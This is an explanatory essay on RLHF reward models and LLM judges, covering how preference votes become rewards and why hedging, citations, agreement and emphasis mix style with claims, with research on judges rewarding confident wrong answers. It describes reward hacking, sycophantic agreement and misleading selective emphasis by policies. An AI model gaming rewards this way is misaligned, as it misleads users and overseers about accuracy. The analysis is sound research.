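# Confidence, citations, agreement and emphasis in reward models: where style and content cannot be separated

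## How preference judgments become rewards, and what counts as style

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments about which answer is better. People compare answers to the same prompt, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The language model being trained, called the policy, then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers also rank finished models by comparing their answers in pairs, often with an LLM judge, a language model that compares or grades answers in place of a human.

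Human raters, reward models and LLM judges all have consistent weaknesses, and training for a high score exploits them. Some concern presentation, such as a preference for long answers or bullet points. Others concern content, such as rewarding invented facts because the rater doesn't check them. Features such as how sure an answer sounds or whether it cites a source are harder to classify, because they are part of the wording but also carry a claim. Knowing exactly what a reward model learns from a preference judgment helps explain why these features cause trouble.

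### From a vote to a score

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how they trained InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. They hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine answers to a prompt from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons. The reward model's training data covered 33,000 prompts.

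Turning those comparisons into scores takes an assumption about how votes arise, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. Every answer has a hidden score *r*, and the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a 50% chance, while a lead of one point gives 73%, two points 88%, and three points 95%. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) points out that adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores.

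The reward model itself is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number instead of a next word. Training adjusts it to make the recorded votes as probable as possible, by minimizing

$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

over all the pairs. Suppose the model puts A two points above B. If the labeler also chose A, the loss is about 0.13 and little changes. If the labeler chose B, the loss is about 2.13 and training pushes the two scores toward each other.

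This formula does not include the labeler's reason for choosing an answer. One labeler may pick the longer answer because it is more thorough and another because it looks more thorough, but their votes have the same effect. Any feature more common in winning answers can become part of the score. The votes are also noisy. Ouyang and colleagues report that their labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and that their reward models predicted the choices of the labelers whose votes they were trained on about 72% of the time.

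### From a score to a policy

In the last stage the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model that training started from. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already used one, and according to Lambert most implementations still do in 2026. The quantity that the policy maximizes, on average over prompts *x* and answers *y*, is

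$$r(x,y) - \beta\, d(x,y), \qquad d(x,y) = \ln \pi(y \mid x) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

where π is the policy, π_ref is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of *d* is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another.

Lambert derives the policy that solves this problem exactly. It is the starting model with the probability of each answer multiplied by exp(*r*/β) and then rescaled. For two answers to one prompt, that means

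$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \times e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$$

For example, let β be 0.1, and suppose a phrase adds half a point to the score. If the starting model would write two answers equally often and only one contains the phrase, the phrase multiplies the odds of that answer by e⁵, or about 148. Real training stops short of the exact solution, but small biases do grow this way. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight skew toward length in the preference data.

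The same formula explains why an exploit can be fluent, ordinary prose. Gibberish that the starting model would write a million times less often than a normal answer needs a reward lead of about 1.4 points before the policy favors it. A paragraph with a firmer tone or a plausible wrong date may be half as likely as the normal answer, so it needs a lead of only 0.07. The penalty falls on improbable text, whether true or false, so a well-written falsehood needs only a small lead.

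Reward hacking is a rise in measured reward without a rise in the quality it was supposed to measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this effect by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters. The experimenters trained a policy against a separate proxy reward model and tracked both scores as the policy drifted from its starting point. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarizes the result as a gold reward that rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, then falls. The 2022 experiments also found that a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given amount of drift but did not measurably improve the gold score. Because the gold standard was itself a reward model, the curve shows how two reward models' scores diverge but does not show how either relates to the truth.

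Some reward hacking is easy to spot, such as the repeated text, sudden changes of language and strings of special characters that Lambert mentions. The cases that matter for separating style from content are harder to spot because they look like good answers.

### The substitution test

A substitution test identifies which stylistic features earn reward. It changes one feature of an answer's wording or layout, keeps every claim the same, and scores both versions. If the scores differ, the reward model is rewarding style. This can be justified, since a numbered list can be easier to follow than a paragraph. A feature becomes a stylistic exploit when the policy adds it because it raises the score, even though it doesn't help the reader.

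Markdown, the plain-text code for headings, lists and bold type, is the clearest case of style that can be separated from content, because removing the asterisks around a bold phrase leaves every word of the answer in place. Length is nearly as clear a case if the extra words only restate what is already there. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists both bold text and length in characters among its five style-related biases.

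Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind on several reward models and LLM judges in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. A language model rewrote each answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to undo the change. Both versions in a pair were therefore rewrites, which kept the rewriter's habits from counting as a difference. The evaluated models preferred the more structured version 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. Across all five features in the study, they disagreed with the majority of human raters in 39.4% of evaluations. People also liked the lists, though, and reward models departed from the human majority on them in only about 15% of cases.

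Keeping every claim fixed is the hard part. One of the study's sample pairs is about the benefits of exercise, and its longer version adds a recommended 30 minutes a day and a fall in cortisol. A reward model that prefers the longer version may be responding to the added information. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) formally defines an edit as meaning-preserving if the substance stays the same and people would still rank the two answers the same way. It defines a reward model as unstable if such an edit flips the model's ranking. Yet one edit that the paper classes as meaning-preserving adds a claim to the worse answer that the response is helpful and safe, which can be false.

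A semantic exploit raises the score through a false claim, and an invented fact is a clear example. *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) uses deliberately flawed answers written by GPT-4, including one on coping with stress that recommends meditation "guided by a professional like John Zen". Removing or changing the name changes the claim, so no rewording can keep the benefit of the detail without the claim. Whether the detail deserves credit depends on whether John Zen exists, which nobody can learn from the answer.

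### Style against substance

Wu and Aji studied how far raters overlook flaws in answers. They had GPT-4 write twelve versions of an answer to each of 40 general-knowledge questions, varying the length, the factual errors and the quality of the English, and they edited versions by hand where GPT-4 had not followed instructions. This gave 5,280 comparisons, counting both orders of presentation. The judges were 377 crowd workers, 20 experts, GPT-4 and Claude-1. Wu and Aji converted the votes into Elo ratings, the form of the Bradley-Terry model used in chess. A lead of 400 points corresponds to ten-to-one odds of being preferred.

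| Version of the answer | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Several minor factual errors, about 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| No factual errors, bad grammar, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

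Crowd workers rated long answers with several major errors 55 points above short correct ones, which means the long answers would win about 58% of the time. Experts rated the short correct answers much higher, though they judged only 200 comparisons. GPT-4 penalized major errors, but it rated answers with several minor errors above short correct ones, and answers with several major errors above correct answers with bad grammar.

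The study became a standard reference for the claim that raters prefer style to truth, but part of its evidence is weaker than the title suggests. A 50-word answer usually contains less information than a 100-word one, and the prompt for the LLM judges listed level of detail among the criteria, so some of the preference for length was a preference for content that the researchers had asked for. Bad grammar is a better test because it leaves most of an answer's claims intact. In that comparison, the crowd preferred answers with major factual errors to ungrammatical ones by ten Elo points, which is close to an even split, while GPT-4 preferred them by 90 points, which is harder to dismiss.

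In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) studied LLM judges on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark that ranks models by their win rate against a baseline. They told the judge to score five criteria separately and give an overall verdict. Averaged over four judge models, the style score had a correlation of 0.999 with the overall score, compared with 0.881 for correctness and 0.114 for conciseness. These correlations do not show what drives the verdict, because a judge that favors an answer may well score it higher on every criterion.

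In their second, more telling experiment, Feuer and colleagues altered the best-performing model's answers in one respect at a time. Reversing one salient fact in each answer lowered the model's score by 13%. Compressing the answers, under an instruction to keep every factual claim, lowered it by 63%, and a sarcastic rewrite under the same instruction lowered it by 96%. The changes differ in size, since the rewrites affected whole answers and the factual edit affected one statement. Even so, a single reversed fact can ruin an answer for the person who relies on it, and the judge's scores fell only slightly. Feuer and colleagues use "stylistic reward hacking" for the verbose, didactic and blandly polite manner that had lifted a small 8-billion-parameter model above GPT-4 on this benchmark.

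Those judges are now old, and some newer reward models treat length differently. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the leader on a standard benchmark, with school mathematics problems. Each problem had a correct solution (171 words on average), a padded version of that solution (477 words) and an incorrect solution of ordinary length. A model without a length bias should choose the correct solution over the incorrect one equally often in both forms. None did. The oldest favored padding, as expected, while several newer ones penalized it, sometimes scoring a short incorrect solution above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected. The same study found that biases toward confident answers and toward agreement with the user persist.

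More capable judges can be unreliable too. In *Style over Substance* (a different paper from Wu and Aji's), Samanta, Shohan and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Flash agreed with people little better than chance when judging conversations among several speakers. That task is narrow and difficult, so the result may not hold for factual questions.

### Four mixed features

It is at least clear what a correction for length or markdown should do, and some leaderboards attempt one by adding such features to the regression that produces their rankings. Hedging, wording that lowers the certainty of a claim, is different because it changes what an answer asserts. It is a mixed feature, meaning a feature of wording that also makes or implies a claim, so its worth depends on facts outside the text. *BiasReducer* (2026) nevertheless treats hedging as a superficial preference to remove, along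 with length, formatting and emoji.

Four such features recur in work on reward models. The first is expressed confidence, as in "the bridge opened in 1932" rather than "I think the bridge opened in 1932". The second is cited sources, as when an answer about a drug dose adds that a clinical trial confirmed it. The third is agreement with the user, as when someone writes that antibiotics cure influenza and the reply begins "You're right". The fourth is selective emphasis, as when an answer about an investment fund opens with its three best years and mentions the losses only in a subordinate clause at the end.

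## When a feature of wording is also a claim

Hedges, citations, words of agreement and points of emphasis all fail the substitution test. An editor can add or remove any of them without changing an answer's main claim, but the edit always changes some other claim.

### The claim inside each feature

"The bridge probably opened in 1932" gives the same date as "The bridge opened in 1932", but with less certainty. Someone engraving the date on a plaque would look it up first if they read the version with "probably". A hedge conveys a probability, even if a vague one, so deleting it makes the answer sound more certain.

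To cite a source is to claim that it exists and that it supports the accompanying statement. Suppose an answer recommends 200 milligrams of a drug and adds that a clinical trial confirmed the dose. If the trial tested only 100 milligrams, the added sentence is false, even if 200 milligrams is the right dose. Moving the citation to a footnote changes its layout but not these claims.

Agreeing with a user endorses what the user believes. In the influenza example, "You're right" confirms a mistake, because influenza is viral and antibiotics act on bacteria. An editor who replaces "You're right" with "Good question" keeps the friendly tone but removes the endorsement. If a reward model scores the two versions differently, nobody can tell whether it responded to the tone or the endorsement.

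Emphasis is the hardest case. In the answer about the investment fund, an editor can move the losses from the end to the first sentence without adding, removing or changing any factual statement. Checked sentence by sentence, the two versions contain the same claims, so the edit passes the test. But they would give an investor different views of the fund, because people expect an answer to open with what matters most. Emphasis fails the test only if an answer's claims include what it implies.

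Researchers can overlook such claims when they design an experiment. One edit in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* calls the worse answer helpful and safe and adds a warning to the better one that it may be harmful or misleading. In one example, the better answer correctly says that delegates signed the Declaration of Independence on August 2, 1776. The warning gives a reader who doesn't know the date a reason to distrust a correct answer, and a reward model that lowers the score may simply be responding to what the warning means.

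| Feature | Claim that it adds | Fact that settles the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed confidence | The answer is this likely to be right | How often answers given with that confidence are right |
| Cited source | A source backs this statement | What the source contains |
| Agreement | The user's belief is correct | Whether the belief is correct |
| Emphasis | The prominent facts matter most | How much each fact bears on the reader's question |

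### How truth changes a feature's worth

The difference between these features and pure style can be put as a formula. Let *V* be the value of an answer to the reader, and let *t* record whether the relevant claim is true or false. The worth of a feature *f* is the difference it makes to that value:

$$\Delta_f(t) = V(\text{with } f,\ t) - V(\text{without } f,\ t)$$

Δ is the same for pure style whether the claim is true or false. A numbered list that saves the reader a few seconds does so either way. Δ for a mixed feature changes in size or in sign. Its size changes with advice to check a dose with a pharmacist, which has some value when the dose is right and far more when it is wrong. Its sign changes with "You're right", which reassures a user who is right but misleads one who is wrong.

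A feature is mixed if it makes or implies a claim. A fact about the world could make "You're right" false, but no fact could make the numbering of a list false. A numbered list could still do more harm than good when the answer is wrong, because a tidy layout makes a false answer easier to absorb and perhaps easier to believe. But the false claims are already in the answer, and the list adds none of its own. An unequal Δ is a sign that a feature may be mixed, and a researcher who finds one still has to check what claim, if any, the feature makes.

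Fein and colleagues give a usable standard for hedging. They compare "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X", and they propose that an unbiased reward model that is capable of the task should rank the four possible cases as follows:

$$r(C) \ge r(C{+}U) \ge r(I{+}U) \ge r(I)$$

Here *C* is a correct answer, *I* is an incorrect one and *U* is the expression of uncertainty. From best to worst, the answers are correct and direct, correct and hedged, incorrect and hedged, and incorrect and direct. Hedging therefore lowers the rank of a correct answer but raises that of an incorrect one. Fein and colleagues want length, by contrast, to have no effect once correctness is fixed.

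Fein and colleagues' standard for agreement reverses in the same way as their standard for hedging. On questions that a reward model can answer unaided, they want the model to side with the user every time the user suggests the correct answer and never when the user suggests a wrong one.

The ordering for hedging uses "greater than or equal to", so a reward model that ignored hedges would satisfy it as long as it ranked correct answers above incorrect ones. The outer inequalities have to be strict for hedges to count. The ordering also depends on whether an answer turned out to be correct, so a lucky guess stated flatly ranks above a careful hedge that proved correct, even though the hedge represented the evidence better. Limiting the standard to reward models that can do the task doesn't solve this problem, because the uncertainty that matters to the reader is the answerer's, not the reward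 model's.

### An average of zero

An ordering doesn't specify how much a hedge lowers or raises the reward. The values below are illustrative, not experimental, but they follow the ordering.

| | Answer is right | Answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1.0 | 0 |
| Hedged | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Effect of hedging | −0.2 | +0.3 |

If a share *p* of the answers are right and hedges fall on right and wrong answers alike, the average effect of hedging is

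$$-0.2p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 - 0.5p$$

When 80% of answers are right, hedging lowers the average value by 0.10. When 40% are right, it raises the average by 0.10. When 60% are right, the gains and losses cancel and the average effect is zero. An analyst running a regression on that last set could conclude that hedging is irrelevant, although every hedge changed the value of its answer by at least 0.2.

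Scores in the same set depend heavily on which answers the model hedges. A model that is right 60% of the time averages 0.60 whether it always hedges or never does. It averages 0.72 if it hedges only its wrong answers and 0.48 if it hedges only its right ones. A coefficient for "hedging" can't distinguish the best of these policies from the worst, because it measures how much the model hedges and ignores which answers it hedges.

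An estimate of the effect of hedging on one set of questions also doesn't apply to another. A developer who measured it on easy questions, where 80% of answers are right, would find a small penalty for hedging. Applying that penalty to hard questions would discourage hedging where it is most useful. The effect of a purely stylistic feature doesn't change in this way. If a numbered list adds 0.1 to the score whether the answer is right or wrong, it adds 0.1 at any level of accuracy. Real reward models can misjudge hedging even more, since all five that Fein and colleagues tested preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones.

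### The older dispute over style and meaning

Critics, philosophers and linguists debated whether style can be separated from content long before reward models existed. *The Status of Style* (Goodman, 1975) starts from the common formula that subject is what an author says and style is how the author says it. The critic Graham Hough had suspected that saying something differently always means saying something different. E. D. Hirsch had tried to defend the formula by arguing for synonymy, the idea that two expressions can mean exactly the same thing.

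Goodman, a philosopher at Harvard, thought that no two terms have exactly the same meaning, but he denied that style depends on exact synonyms. It only requires that what someone says and how they say it can vary independently. People can say nearly the same thing in very different ways, and they can use one style for many subjects. This defense of separability is more durable than one based on perfect synonyms because it needs only approximate sameness of meaning.

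Conversely, Goodman argued that a difference in content can also be a difference in style. If one historian writes about a period in terms of military conflicts and another in terms of social changes, he counts that as a difference in style as real as any difference in wording. For him the line between form and content "does not coincide with but cuts across" the line between style and everything else. He holds that style consists of those features of what a work says, expresses or displays that are characteristic of an author, period, place or school, so it works somewhat like a signature.

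Goodman's two historians differ in what they choose to emphasize, so his example is close to the case of the investment fund. His definition of style also covers a language model's habit of opening with "You're right", even though each instance endorses a particular belief. Goodman wanted to explain how people recognize styles in art, so his definition gives no guidance on what to reward. It does show that calling a feature "style" doesn't settle whether it makes a claim.

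Linguists encountered a similar problem in more practical work. William Labov, a pioneer of the statistical study of everyday speech, counted how often different groups used alternative forms, such as two pronunciations of the same word. Christensen and Jensen recount in *Analysing and Explaining Syntactic Variation* that he defined these variants as alternate ways of saying "the same" thing. The definition suits pronunciation, because dropping the final *g* of "working" doesn't change the word's meaning. Researchers then extended the method to grammar.

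In *Where does the sociolinguistic variable stop?*, Lavandera (1978) objected to extending the variable beyond the level of sound, because units such as words and constructions "each have by definition a meaning". Two groups that favor different constructions may therefore be saying different things, and a researcher who counts the constructions as equivalent would mistake a difference in meaning for one in style. Counting hedges and then adjusting for them as style carries the same risk.

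Weiner and Labov (1983), in *Constraints on the agentless passive*, defended the approach by narrowing "meaning" to the link between a sentence and a state of affairs, which excludes differences of focus and emphasis. As evidence, they described a break-in at a liquor closet in their building. Weiner asked people standing around the broken door what had happened. All ten described the same event, but five used a passive such as "The liquor closet got broken into" and five used an active sentence such as "They broke into the liquor closet".

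Even here, the choice of words could add meaning. Weiner and Labov observe that "they" tends to exclude the speaker, who might well want to deny involvement in an act like stealing. "They broke in" suggests that the speaker is innocent, while the passive leaves the matter open. A linguist counting passives can treat the two sentences as equivalent, but someone investigating the break-in perhaps can't.

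Under the narrow definition, citations and agreement are still content, because each makes a claim that may be true or false. Emphasis is style by definition, but that doesn't show that emphasis can't mislead. Hedging could be either. Adding "I think" to a statement about when a bridge opened doesn't change the year it opened, but it does describe the speaker's state of mind.

The exchange did not end in agreement. Romaine (1981), in *On the Problem of Syntactic Variation*, replied to both sides that the most serious issue was which theory of meaning and language use the field should build on. Chalcraft (2005), in *Syntactic variation and synonymy*, said there was still controversy over which kind of sameness counts.

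In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice offered a theory that suits the disputed cases. He distinguished what a speaker says from what the speaker implicates, which is what a listener can infer by assuming the speaker is cooperative. Cooperative speakers give as much information as the exchange requires, assert only what they believe and have adequate evidence for, stay relevant and are clear. Listeners rely on these expectations to fill in what a speaker leaves out.

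In Grice's best-known example, a teacher writes a reference for a student applying for a job in philosophy and says only that the student has excellent English and attends tutorials regularly. Both statements may be true, but readers conclude that the student is no good at philosophy, because a cooperative referee would have mentioned anything better. The investment answer works the same way. Readers expect large losses to be mentioned near the top, so putting them at the end implies that they are minor. Researchers use the term "paltering" for misleading someone with true statements.

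The theory also explains why confident wording is informative. If listeners expect speakers to have adequate evidence for what they assert, a statement without a hedge implies that the speaker has that evidence. An unhedged answer is therefore not a neutral baseline.

Grice's account explains why rewriting an answer doesn't reliably isolate its style. He held that most conversational implicatures survive a change of wording as long as the speaker says the same thing. A recommendation letter that omits a student's ability in philosophy would still imply that he is weak at it if the prose were warmer. Implicatures that arise from the manner of speaking are the exception, because they depend on the phrasing. If a reviewer writes that a singer produced sounds corresponding closely to the score of a song, readers infer that the singing was bad, which they would not infer from "sang". A rewrite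 that preserves every stated fact can therefore remove an implied claim or introduce a new one.

Implied claims are still weaker than stated ones. A speaker can cancel an implicature by adding a remark, as the referee could by writing "and she is also a fine philosopher". Readers can also infer more than an answer gave them reason to. Both points favor judging emphasis more leniently than an invented fact, but emphasis is still partly a matter of content.

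### Where separation works

The case for treating style as separable from content is strongest when two wordings convey the same probability. For example, readers might take both "The bridge probably opened in 1932" and "Chances are that the bridge opened in 1932" to mean a likelihood of about 75%. No fact about the bridge could then make one wording more accurate than the other, so a preference between them is a preference about style. A developer could reward the plainer version without rewarding a false claim.

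The other features can also be worded in different ways that make the same claim. A reference can appear in a footnote or in the sentence itself, and "That's correct" endorses a belief as fully as "You're right". A writer can give a risk the same prominence with a heading or with an opening sentence. The choice among such wordings is the stylistic part of every mixed feature. The substitution test works when an edit swaps one of these wordings for another, but it fails when the edit adds or removes the feature, because that changes the claim.

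According to Christensen and Jensen, sociolinguists now apply this idea by counting only contexts in which the alternative wordings do the same job in the conversation. Weiner and Labov describe an earlier experiment of Labov's in which people interpreted "He got arrested" and "He was arrested" alike in general contexts. When Labov added "to test the law", many more of them concluded that the man had arranged his own arrest from the version with "got" than from the version with "was". Two wordings can therefore be equivalent in most sentences but differ in a few that a researcher can identify.

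To apply this method to reward models, one would group hedges by the probability readers attach to them, then look for stylistic preferences only within each group. This would separate a penalty for clumsy phrasing from a penalty for uncertainty. But the grouping depends on evidence about readers, who may disagree about how likely "probably" is. Christensen and Jensen add that requiring the same conversational function leaves a similar problem, since someone still has to decide which functions count as the same. Emphasis is harder to group than the other features because some fact has to come first in any answer, and no order is neutral.

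### Developers' written rules

AI developers face the same sorting problem when they write down how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as a formal framework for model behavior. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. The Model Spec and the constitution both require honesty, but they sort the four features differently.

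The Model Spec gives each principle a level of authority. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, outlines an early 2025 edition, listing "Do not lie" and "Don't be sycophantic" at the user level and "Express uncertainty" at the lower guideline level, along with "Be creative". A single user-level rule covers factual, reasoning and formatting errors, so it applies to both a citation that misreports its source and a badly formatted table. The rules relevant to emphasis are the one on taking an objective point of view and the one against lying, which in that edition also covers deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding.

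The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) allows no customization or personalization to override a principle above the guideline level, except for legal compliance. OpenAI encourages outside developers to follow the same policy but doesn't require it. If the principles have kept their earlier levels, a personality setting in ChatGPT could change how readily the assistant expresses doubt but could not permit flattery. The *Model Spec* would then be treating expressed confidence as partly a matter of style and agreement as a matter of honesty.

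Anthropic's constitution treats confidence as part of honesty. Claude should convey a belief with neither more nor less confidence than it has. The constitution also treats emphasis as part of honesty, and divides it much as Grice's theory would. Claude may choose what to stress and may frame painful news with compassion, but creating a false impression through selective framing or technically true statements counts as deception. The constitution treats flattery largely as a failure of helpfulness, because it doesn't serve the user's real interests. An invented source would be a false statement under either company's rules.

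Honesty in this sense depends on whether a model's words match its beliefs, whereas the ordering from Fein and colleagues depends on whether they match the truth. A model that wrongly believes the bridge opened in 1931 and says so flatly is honest but still ranks last. OpenAI's first Model Spec, from May 2024, came closer to that ordering, ranking a confident right answer first, then a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and finally a confident wrong one. A rater comparing two answers can't see what either model believed and often doesn't know which answer is true, so the rater can't apply either standard from the wording alone.

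## How reward models and judges treat confidence and hedging

Raters who can't tell which of two answers is true still have to pick one, and they may pick the one that sounds more confident. The reward model can learn this preference from their votes, and the policy can then learn it from the reward model. Hedged answers may also be worse in other ways, so comparing the same answer with and without the hedge isolates the effect of hedging better than comparing different answers.

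### Annotators

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowd workers rate answers from 1 to 5 for overall quality and another group mark specific errors. Refusing to answer lowered the quality rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less. The workers also agreed less about factual errors than about refusals, which are easier to spot.

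The researchers then varied the tone by giving the models hidden instructions to write as if they were very knowledgeable, or to be cautious and uncertain, as if they didn't know the topic. They also checked 300 answers for each type of error themselves to estimate the true error rates. The crowd workers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive answers. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious answers.

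The instructions changed the content of the answers as well as their tone. Refusals rose from 3.5% to 24% under the cautious instruction, and even excluding refusals, the cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The evidence of bias therefore depends on the gap between the crowdworkers' error counts and those of Hosking and colleagues, who concede that their own counts are not strictly unbiased. They also found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive an answer seemed and its quality rating, but this may be because good answers sound more assertive.

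Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for the same preference in four datasets used to train an open reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Strengtheners, which express greater certainty with phrases such as "I'm certain", were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). The raters seem to have disliked hedges without favoring strengtheners. However, the differences are small, and because the two texts in each pair were different answers, the hedged ones may have lost for other reasons.

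### Reward models

Zhou and colleagues next tested the reward model itself, a 2023 model from the OpenAssistant project built on a small language model called DeBERTa. They gave it questions such as "What is the capital of Palau?" with only the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, strengthened ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. If these scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged openings means that the plain one would be preferred 99.7% of the time. A small preference in the data had apparently become a very large one in the scores. However, the openings contained no answer, so the test doesn't show how the model scores correct or incorrect answers, and a hedge may lower the score much less in a complete answer.

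Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran a cleaner test in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, using RewardBench, a standard test set that pairs a better and a worse answer to each prompt. They added a random confidence score to each answer, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3), along with an instruction explaining the scale. They then compared two copies of the same answer that differed only in this number. The reward models consistently favored the copy with the high number, whether the answer was the better or worse of its pair. When the better answer had the low number and the worse answer had the high one, the models chose the worse answer far more often than they had without the numbers.

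Fein and colleagues tested wording rather than numbers on five reward models, some of them much newer. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before short answers to questions from four datasets covering mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The table gives unweighted averages over the four datasets. The last column shows how many percentage points accuracy falls when only the correct answer is hedged.

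| Reward model | Prefers hedged wrong answer to direct wrong answer | Prefers hedged correct answer to direct wrong answer | Accuracy lost to the hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 34% | 40% | 9.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5% | 28% | 30.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13% | 53% | 23.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26% | 52% | 22.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 5% | 46% | 27.1 |

The mean loss of accuracy was 22.6 points. When both answers were wrong, the models favored the direct one over the hedged one in 19 of the 20 pairings of model and dataset. The exception was AllenAI-Llama-8B on PlausibleQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, where it favored the hedged answer 62.6% of the time. Skywork-Llama-8B led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard when the study was written, yet it favored a hedged correct answer over a direct wrong one slightly less than half the time.

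DeBERTa, which Zhou and colleagues had also tested, lost the least accuracy. It had little to lose, because it did no better than chance on these questions even without the hedge. Still, the newer models are far more accurate and penalize the hedge at least as heavily. The study used a single, rather strong hedge on one-line answers, so "probably" in the middle of a long answer may be penalized less.

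### LLM judges

LLM judges show a similar bias even when they have the correct answer. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark with 2,000 question-answering items and 823 pairs of answers to instructions. GPT-4o inserted hedges or strengtheners into existing answers, and people checked that the results read naturally. In the question-answering part, the judge received a reference answer and only had to mark another answer as correct or incorrect, so hedging should not have affected its verdict.

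On correct answers written by GPT-4, the smallest judge, Llama-3-8B, was right 95.0% of the time when the answer was plain, 90.1% when it was strengthened with confident wording and 47.8% when it was hedged. Hedging lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 92.7% to 73.7% but raised GPT-4-turbo's slightly, from 86.5% to 88.5%. In the paired part, where the judge had to pick the correct answer out of two, hedging the correct one lowered accuracy by 30 points for Llama-3-8B and by only five for GPT-4o. Larger judges were generally steadier, but all five judges are now old, and their scores don't show how a current judge would behave.

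Nine people did the question-answering task on a sample of 100 items, three for each version. Their accuracy was 87.3% for plain answers, 87.3% for strengthened ones and 87.0% for hedged ones. Unlike the crowd workers whom assertive answers had misled, these nine had an answer key. People seem to rely on tone only when they can't easily check the facts, whereas tone affected the LLM judges' verdicts even though they had the key.

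The bias against hedging is large enough to reverse a ranking. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o beat the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo in 58.6% of comparisons. Adding hedges to GPT-4o's answers, without changing their substance, cut its win rate to 22.8%, a loss of about 270 Elo points. Some loss might be fair, because a model that hedges everything doesn't help the reader find its mistakes, but it is hard to justify ranking GPT-4o far below a weaker model on that ground.

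### The unmarked sentence

EMBER labels an answer without hedges or strengtheners "neutral", and most of its judges preferred these answers. Readers treat plain answers as confident, though, so this preference doesn't show that the judges favor a moderate tone. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities, along with the opening of an imaginary assistant's reply, and asked whether they would rely on the assistant or look up the answer later. Participants relied on the assistant nearly 90% of the time when the opening contained a strengthener, and just as often when it was plain, such as "The answer is". When the opening contained a hedge, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

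A plain sentence therefore conveys about as much confidence as "I'm certain", at least to these readers, who all lived in the United States. Adding the strengthener makes the sentence longer without making people trust it more. This may be why raters and reward models can penalize strengtheners and still reward confidence.

It also makes the problem harder to spot. A policy can sound surer than it should just by leaving out "I think", and a developer who searches its answers for phrases like "definitely" or "without a doubt" will find nothing wrong.

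Researchers disagree about whether a plain statement counts as confident. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a grading prompt that treats the absence of uncertain wording as confidence, and gives the lowest mark to confident answers that are entirely wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) puts plain statements in a middle category with words such as "likely", and reserves the top category for words such as "definitely". If a bridge opened in 1932, the sentence "The bridge opened in 1931" is a confident error under the first scheme but falls in the middle category under the second. The same model could therefore look badly overconfident in one study and fairly modest in the other.

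Rating how much certainty an answer expresses is difficult, even with written definitions. The two raters in *Wrong with Confidence* initially had an agreement score of 0.498, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They reached 1.0 only after rereading the definitions and scoring the answers again.

### Do hedged answers deserve lower scores?

Models may hedge when they don't know the answer, in which case penalizing hedging would also penalize weak answers. Zhou and colleagues found some evidence for this when they prompted nine models to express their certainty on multiple-choice questions. Of the confidently worded answers, 53% were correct, compared with 32% of the hedged ones and the 25% expected from guessing. A rater who knows nothing about the subject therefore has good reason to prefer the confident answer.

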